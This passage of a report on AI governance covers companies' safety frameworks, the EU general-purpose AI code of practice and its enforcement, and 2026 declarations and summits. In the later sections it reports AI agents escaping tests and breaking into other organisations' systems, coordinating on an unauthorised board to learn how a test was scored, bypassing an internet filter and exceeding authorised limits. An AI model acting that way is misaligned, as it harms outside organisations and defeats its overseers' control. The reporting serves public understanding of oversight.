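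The other eight signatories are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some sources therefore count six companies without a framework, while others count eight.

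### What the frameworks say

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

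Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. G42 was third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54%, which means many of the gaps reflect what companies chose to write rather than what is possible.

Stelling and colleagues caution that their standard is deliberately high, because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They scored the text of each framework, so a careful company with a vague document may score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. They also measured whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason to be cautious about G42's third place.

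The frameworks are weakest on pausing, where the Seoul text was strongest. Most use phrases such as "may consider" and usually leave the final decision to the company's executives. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Google DeepMind's allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from models competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking their frameworks.

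Companies may also break a clear promise. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyberattack skills, and xAI left the limits out of its final framework, published the following month.

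### How the promises changed afterwards

Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 commitments that had changed meaningfully. About 75% of these changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

That percentage leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them, companies strengthened or added about 250 commitments and loosened 230, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. But a new promise may not make up for the loss of an old one. Meta alone added 57 commitments in one revision, and a simple tally gives a minor procedure the same weight as a promise to stop.

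Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about the changes from the company's own account of each revision. Readers couldn't clearly identify 64% of the changes this way. About half of those were mentioned only by general type, without their direction or substance, and the rest weren't mentioned at all. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a danger level partly as AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped both the doubling and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels.

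In their own accounts of the changes, companies were more likely to leave out those that weakened a commitment (70%) than those that strengthened one (52%). Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything, because the staff who write these accounts may be keener on the new commitments. The exact figures are uncertain because Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes independently.

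*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is more optimistic than Zhu and describes companies as moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements for research, testing and release. Both may be right, because a company can make its everyday safety procedures more detailed while loosening the promises that could stop a launch.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company pledged not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the policy's danger levels. It released the model after strengthening the security of the model's weights and making its safeguards harder to get around.

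Anthropic's pledge always depended on what its rivals did. The version in force in 2025 said that if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small", so the company might lower its own requirements.

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one developer's pause does little good if the others carry on. The two racing companies in the earlier example faced the same problem.

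METR, which had helped Anthropic develop the original policy, criticized the change. Its policy director saw it as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no point at which anyone had to stop.

Anthropic's reason is strong if its rivals would race whatever it did. It is weaker if some would be careful as long as they expected Anthropic to be, because dropping the pledge gives them less reason to expect that. Nobody outside the companies knows which is true. Either way, Anthropic kept to its policy when that meant adding safeguards to a product it could still sell, but dropped the part that might have left it with no new product to sell.

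Anthropic explained its decision at length, whereas xAI has published no explanation for any of its revisions. Zhu counted 86 changes that mattered in version 3.0, of which 56 loosened a commitment and 4 strengthened one. In its explanation, Anthropic did not mention 27 of the 86, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous. It may not have broken that promise, since it still sets its own thresholds, but the commitments made nobody responsible for deciding whether it had.

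### The Hiroshima code

The G7 countries published their code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Its eleven commitments cover subjects such as risk management, data protection, technical standards and public reporting. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed the code the way they signed the White House commitments. Since 2025, companies have been able to use an OECD framework to report on how they follow the code.

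A shared set of questions would have made the White House study easier. If a company leaves a question about insider threats blank, readers can see that it didn't answer, whereas a researcher searching its website can't tell whether the information is missing or just hard to find. Anthropic already does something similar on a web page that lists its promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit next to what it has done about each one.

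Better reporting doesn't necessarily mean better conduct, because a company could answer every question by describing what it was already doing. To show that the Hiroshima framework had changed a company, researchers would need to find a practice that the company started or improved because it had to report on it. Neither the White House study nor SaferAI's assessment looked for such cases.

### What the promises caused

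The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The early group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues think the early signers scored higher because their business practices fitted the commitments better.

Six of the seven early signers made up the Frontier Model Forum at the time of the study, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. Inflection's score is only one case, but it suggests that signing early was not enough for a high score.

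The more likely cause is something the six had in common before they signed. A company that already employs people to attack its models can promise red-teaming at no extra cost and then score well on it. It is also the kind of company that governments approach first and that helps found an industry forum on safety. Signing, membership and a good score would then all result from the earlier decision to hire those people.

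Researchers could separate these causes if they knew when each practice began. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they did differently because of it. The study had no comparison group, since all sixteen companies in it had signed.

The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison between companies that signed and companies that did not. All twelve companies with a framework had signed, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published one. Three other Chinese companies (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) signed but have not published a framework. For these five companies, what happened in China seems to have mattered more than signing in Seoul.

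Alibaba and DeepSeek had instead made promises in China, where they were among seventeen companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The commitments included testing models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks but hasn't published what it found, so here too a lack of published results doesn't prove that a company did nothing.

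The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that the Seoul summit had some effect. The summit can't have caused Anthropic's framework, which came out eight months earlier, but most of the twelve appeared in the ten months after it. Companies such as Naver and Cohere were under less pressure than OpenAI to explain how they would handle extremely capable models, so it is hard to see why they would have written frameworks so soon without the summit. The Seoul commitments probably spread a practice a few leading companies had already started. Anyone could also check whether a company had published a framework as promised.

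The frameworks later gained some legal force. The European code of practice requires its signatories to have one, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. A company might respond by promising less. Zhu's figures show no sign of this so far, though eight revisions are too few to settle the question. Loosening made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in three revisions before the California law took effect and 72% in five after it.

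### Checking whether companies keep their word

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Suppose a framework says that before releasing a model, the company will test whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The reviewers would ask for the test records, interview the people who ran the tests, and check that executives saw the results before approving the launch. Companies' silence would be less of a problem because the reviewers could see documents that the company would never publish.

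Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts in each subject |
| **Evidence** | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and how staff follow procedures |
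| **What the public learns** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| **If the company has broken its framework** | No delay | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| **Timing** | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Research shows that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A company's board would also learn from an audit whether managers were following the policy it had approved.

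The main danger is that reviewers could leak secrets or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviews also cost money and staff time, which small companies find harder to spare.

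Anthropic and G42 had both committed to outside reviews by May 2025. Anthropic's reviews were to happen about once a year and check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept anyone safe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

A review can only be as demanding as the framework it checks. A company that has written only that it "may consider" a pause complies whether it pauses or not. A company could also remove an awkward promise shortly before a review. Zhu would therefore require companies to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that reviewers could report on dropped promises as well as those kept.

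Letting a company choose and pay its own reviewer also creates a conflict of interest, because a reviewer that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An international body could help by keeping a list of approved reviewers and assigning them to companies. The American nuclear industry does something similar, with its own institute choosing the review team instead of the plant being reviewed.

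Homewood and colleagues also say that a published result would show competitors that a company was following its safety measures, and might reduce the pressure to release untested models. The minimalist version would not do this, because rivals would learn that a review took place but not whether the company passed.

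## The European code of practice: a voluntary text with a law behind it

Companies faced no legal penalty for breaking the promises they made in Washington and Seoul. The European Union's code of practice covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Like those promises, the code is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with the AI Act, a law that companies must obey whether they sign the code or not. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe.

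### Who wrote the code

Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, must encourage codes of practice. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They divided into four working groups. The AI Office chose their chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest, according to the Commission.

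These experts published three drafts, discussing each with the working groups and taking written comments before rewriting it. The first drew on nearly 430 submissions. The companies that make the models also had their own workshops. By the end, more than 1,400 people and organisations had taken part and sent over 1,600 responses, according to a message to participants published by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies. The final text, by 13 experts, came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

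BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that campaigners wanted companies to disclose more about the copyrighted work they train on, while companies questioned whether this was feasible. Early drafts required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft made this optional, a setback for campaigners. The final text names four dangers that these developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It mentions risks to fundamental rights only in general terms. Companies and campaigners both commented on the drafts, so readers can't tell from the changes alone whose comments led to them.

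BABL AI describes the chairs and vice-chairs as experts in computer science, AI law and governance. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, led the group on technical safeguards. Anka Reuel, who had called for an international AI agency in 2023, was a vice-chair of another group. The code needed lawyers because it interprets a statute, whereas the expert agency described earlier would draw on five disciplines but employ no lawyers. More economists might also have helped, since companies complained about feasibility and an economist could have estimated the cost of each rule to them.

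### What signing gains

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every company that provides a general-purpose model. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act generally identifies as those trained using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act but must prove compliance another way, which could be "more burdensome and time-consuming", according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code itself creates no legal obligations.

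A company that refuses to sign the code may still have to follow much of it in practice. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters another way. If he is right, the Office will use the experts' text to judge every provider.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No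 Chinese company is on the list.

Meta had signed the Washington and Seoul commitments, which no regulator could fine it for breaking. It may have disliked the European code more, but a company also has reason to read a promise more carefully when a regulator will use it as a standard.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

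The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a larger company, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of sales. A company that expected to gain more than that by skipping a long safety test might risk the fine. But it would have to pay out of its profits, which are smaller than its sales, and the Commission can also take a model off the market.

This gives the AI Office a power that most testing institutes lack, because those institutes depend on companies' consent. A regulation in force since 10 August covers how companies must provide access and how the Commission chooses outside experts to help with the tests. It also covers companies' right to see the file and answer preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

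But another government can obstruct the EU. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

### What happened to one safety rule

Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets specified standards of risk management. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish such frameworks but had much more freedom over what to put in them.

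xAI signed the safety chapter at about the time it was finishing its framework, the one from which it dropped its specific limits on dangerous abilities. Signing the chapter did not prevent this, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

Mistral signed the whole code but still had no published framework in September 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, or it may not have had a model advanced enough to need one. The number of Seoul signatories with a published framework has not risen since the code came out.

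The twelve existing frameworks had large gaps in areas that matter to a regulator. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. These scores date from before the Commission could impose fines.

A company may give the AI Office a fuller framework than the one it publishes, so the public can't tell whether the code has made companies stricter. The Office could help by stating each year which frameworks met the code's standards, without revealing their contents.

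### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission can fine a company that gives false or misleading answers.

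The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that all the companies had replied to the safety questions. But the AI Office still did not know enough about that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their tests and broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The AI Office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

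Both companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The duty to report is of little use for incidents a company hasn't noticed.

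In late November the Commission was still gathering information, and accounts of its work mention no fine. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament who wanted the Commission to go further. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and that the EU needs staff who can check claims about test results or computing power.

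The AI Office has about 125 staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

There is also a dispute over whether the law covers testing, which is when the summer's incidents happened. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If the parliamentarians are right, the AI Office has little power over a model that causes damage before it goes on the market.

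A large fine could also anger the US government. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe retaliation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

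### Did the law strengthen the experts or weaken their text?

The law may have given companies a reason to accept the experts' advice without convincing them that it was right. Thirteen experts with no power over any company wrote the code, and most of the leading American developers signed it. Those signatures are some evidence that the law made the experts persuasive, but many of the same companies had signed a text in Seoul that had no law behind it, and Google signed the code while still objecting to parts of it.

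The companies' answers to the AI Office are better evidence that the law made a difference. When researchers compared companies' conduct with their White House promises, they had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. The Commission can ask directly about outside testing and monitoring, and can penalise a misleading reply. A spokesman said the law had already forced companies to hand over information but declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge how much the Commission learned.

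The other reading is that the threat of law drove companies to lobby for a weaker text. They could do so in three rounds of comments and in their own workshops. The change on discrimination fits this reading, although the chairs may have thought that other laws dealt with discrimination better. Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's partial signature count against it, because companies that had got the text they wanted would have had little to object to.

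Both readings are probably partly right. Companies spent months bargaining over the experts' wording, which suggests they expected it to matter. More importantly, though, the published frameworks don't show that the final text made any company do something it wasn't already doing. In February 2026, Anthropic, a full signatory, even dropped its pledge to pause.

That was six months before the Commission could fine anyone, so it is weak evidence of how companies will behave now. A fairer test would compare the frameworks that companies gave the AI Office before August 2026 with their next versions. If xAI restored specific limits after the Office objected to their absence, that would be good evidence that the law had given the experts' advice more influence.

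## Appeals, pauses and new pledges in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments for common rules while the European Commission was questioning them about agents that had escaped their tests. Governments responded with a UN Security Council session, a declaration in Paris and a summit in Barbados. The companies also slowed some of their own work, mostly after accidents with their own models rather than at the request of an international body.

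### Accidents and pauses from July to September

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR also found that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

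On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause for models it was preparing to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

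Company staff also called for a slower pace, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

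On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days it had announced a much wider pause in training and testing its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to its own agents' behaviour.

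A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

### At the Security Council

Altman was already asking for international rules before the Hugging Face incident. At the G7 summit in June he said countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails for AI, and that they should not leave safety to technology companies, according to SecurityWeek. A week earlier the Trump administration had stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the sign that American officials took the danger seriously but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

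On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The leaders' reasons include recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

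Altman addressed the Security Council in person two days later, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appeared by video. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that the risks were bigger than any one company. Altman denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. Yet both companies had released new models in the week after their first calls to "pace the frontier".

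In his UN address the day before, Donald Trump said that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions, but the United States can veto them. The session was therefore unlikely to produce rules for American companies, whatever their chief executives asked for.

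### The White House Accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The outside auditor is an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which named nobody to check them. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

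The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, but reports on the later meetings in Paris and Barbados do not mention that it took place.

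This dialogue could matter more than a declaration with many signatories, because the two governments together have authority over most frontier companies. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, for example, a quick explanation through the channel might stop China from treating it as a deliberate attack. Agreeing to slow down would be much harder than explaining an incident, and neither government has promised to slow down.

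### What the Paris Call asks for

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). That wording accommodates both those who put safeguards first and those who put access first, but leaves open what to do when the two conflict.

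The table gives the main duties, drawn from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a summary in ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper.

| Who | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Developers | Tell the public what their advanced models can do, their limits and their known risks; let qualified independent experts evaluate them; create ways to interrupt them; strengthen internal oversight |
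| Governments | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders; open confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Developers and governments together | Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents |

The public repository of test results could be the most useful part. If two companies tested their models for the same hacking skills and published the results in the same form, a hospital choosing between the models could compare them. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that such results would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. But the signatories promised to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and a company could try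 to classify an embarrassing result as sensitive. They also didn't commit to including stress tests and risk assessments, writing only that the repository "could" include them.

The signatories also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise adds little in a country without such standards. In the European Union, the companies already had to obey the AI Act.

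The promise to create ways of interrupting a model is hard to apply to Mistral, another signatory, because Mistral lets anyone download many of its models. If the promise covers every advanced model, Mistral may have to stop releasing the weights of its best ones. Limiting the promise to models that a company runs itself would avoid this, but it would leave out the copies that are hardest to control.

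The signatories thought the international network of testing institutes could help make results comparable and available to more countries. Of the six governments that signed at the launch, only Canada and France belong to the network in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands take part through the European Union, while Norway and Bahrain are not in the network.

Companies had already made promises together in Seoul, so the French presidency was generous in describing the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Unlike the Seoul text, the Call also gives governments duties. One concerns whistleblowers, because employees who report a danger need legal protection that employers cannot be relied on to offer.

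### Who signed, and what happens if they break their word

The Prime Minister of Canada listed these signatories on 9 November:

- six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four research and civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

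Other counts from that week mostly mix up attendees and signatories. Executives from seven companies attended the meeting, but ten companies signed. Global News named Japan as an early supporter, although Japan was not on the official list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did attend and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

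By the Barbados summit, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. If each represents one country or company, the number of governments had tripled while only one more company had joined.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta had signed in Seoul, and had signed the White House Accord six weeks before the Paris Call, so they did not oppose voluntary promises in general. They may have disliked this text, or been reluctant to sign an international declaration after Trump had rejected global regulation.

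Some of the ten companies that signed have little to do with the dangers described in the text. Synthesia, for example, makes software for producing videos with AI presenters. OpenAI and Anthropic matter much more because they train some of the most capable models.

Yoshua Bengio signed on behalf of LawZero, his research organisation, although he had refused to recommend policy in his role as co-chair of the UN Panel. Critics of the Panel may not care about the difference between the two roles.

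The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. In Seoul, each company had at least promised to set its own limits. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how well the promises can work without the two leading AI countries.

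Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the contents of the Call. But he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". The White House commitments did work in part, since the average company could show that it had kept about half of them. His point still holds for the promises that demand the most of companies, as what happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause suggests.

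Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the matters on which the participants wanted immediate results, but the official Canadian copy does not. The difference is small but unfortunate, because verification means checking whether somebody has kept a promise.

### Macron's condition for market access

Macron later argued, in a video message to the Barbados summit, that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. This would compel companies to accept the principles unless they gave up the market. The proposal resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, except that their scheme would certify countries rather than companies.

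France could not easily do this alone, because the European Union sets most of the rules for selling products across its common market. But Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported that the list of participants at the Paris meeting included no official EU representative. If the EU adopted the condition, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to sign.

But signing would prove little, because a company could accept the principles and then sell its model without ever letting outside experts examine it. To prevent this, governments would have to turn each principle into a test that a company can fail, such as whether independent experts had access to the model for at least four weeks before release. They would then be writing detailed rules like those already in the EU's code. The American government would probably also treat the condition as a trade barrier, as it has treated European fines.

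### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety shortly before António Guterres was due to leave office as secretary-general at the end of December. At the end of the summit, he called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which he described as a common foundation for AI safety. He said that governments were too often "playing catch-up" and that protections remained fragmented.

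Guterres also worried that power was moving from states to a few companies and people. He said that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the United Nations, were not equipped for this. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in that concentration of power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries.

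Suppose an AI agent that a Californian company is testing breaks into a hospital's computers in Barbados. The company may have to report this to authorities in California or Brussels, but Barbados has no office that regularly receives such reports. A common framework could define a serious incident, say which governments the company must inform, and give it 48 hours to do so. Small countries would gain most, because companies have little commercial reason to heed their concerns.

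The summit left nearly all of this undecided. Guterres asked states to start talks, and dpa-AFX's report mentions no draft text, deadline or decision on whether the framework would be binding. A new secretary-general will have to take up the idea. If the talks need American agreement, they could easily end in another set of principles.

Britain may offer a smaller forum, the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of the G20 that year, and offered the expertise of Britain's testing institute. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus.

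### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei said Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported him as saying that no security incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the decision.

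Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei described this as a first measure to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.

Fourteen days is a short wait. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, the newest one would be unavailable for this research for 56 days, or about 15% of the year. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during each wait, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over it. The wait could still be useful if testers spent it looking for signs that the new model would sabotage research or hide what it was doing.

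On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. They reasoned that people might be unable to understand or challenge the decisions of a far more capable system, even one that is trying to follow instructions. Under their proposal, developers would need extra safeguards before a system crossed each successive threshold.

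The thresholds will be hard to define. A model may be far better than any mathematician at some proofs and still manage a small shop badly, so its abilities can't be compared with a person's on a single scale. OpenAI suggests using evaluations and monitorability (how well people can follow what a system is doing). Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure, and no agreed way to decide whether a model can safely help train its successor.

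OpenAI also asked for common industry standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. It said its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. This is the problem in the earlier example of two racing companies, and OpenAI is describing it from experience. It also qualifies what Altman told the Security Council in September, since OpenAI can slow down on its own but puts itself at a disadvantage when it does.

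### Why the companies acted

The table gives the likeliest cause of each action and how good the evidence for it is.

| Action | Likeliest cause | Evidence |
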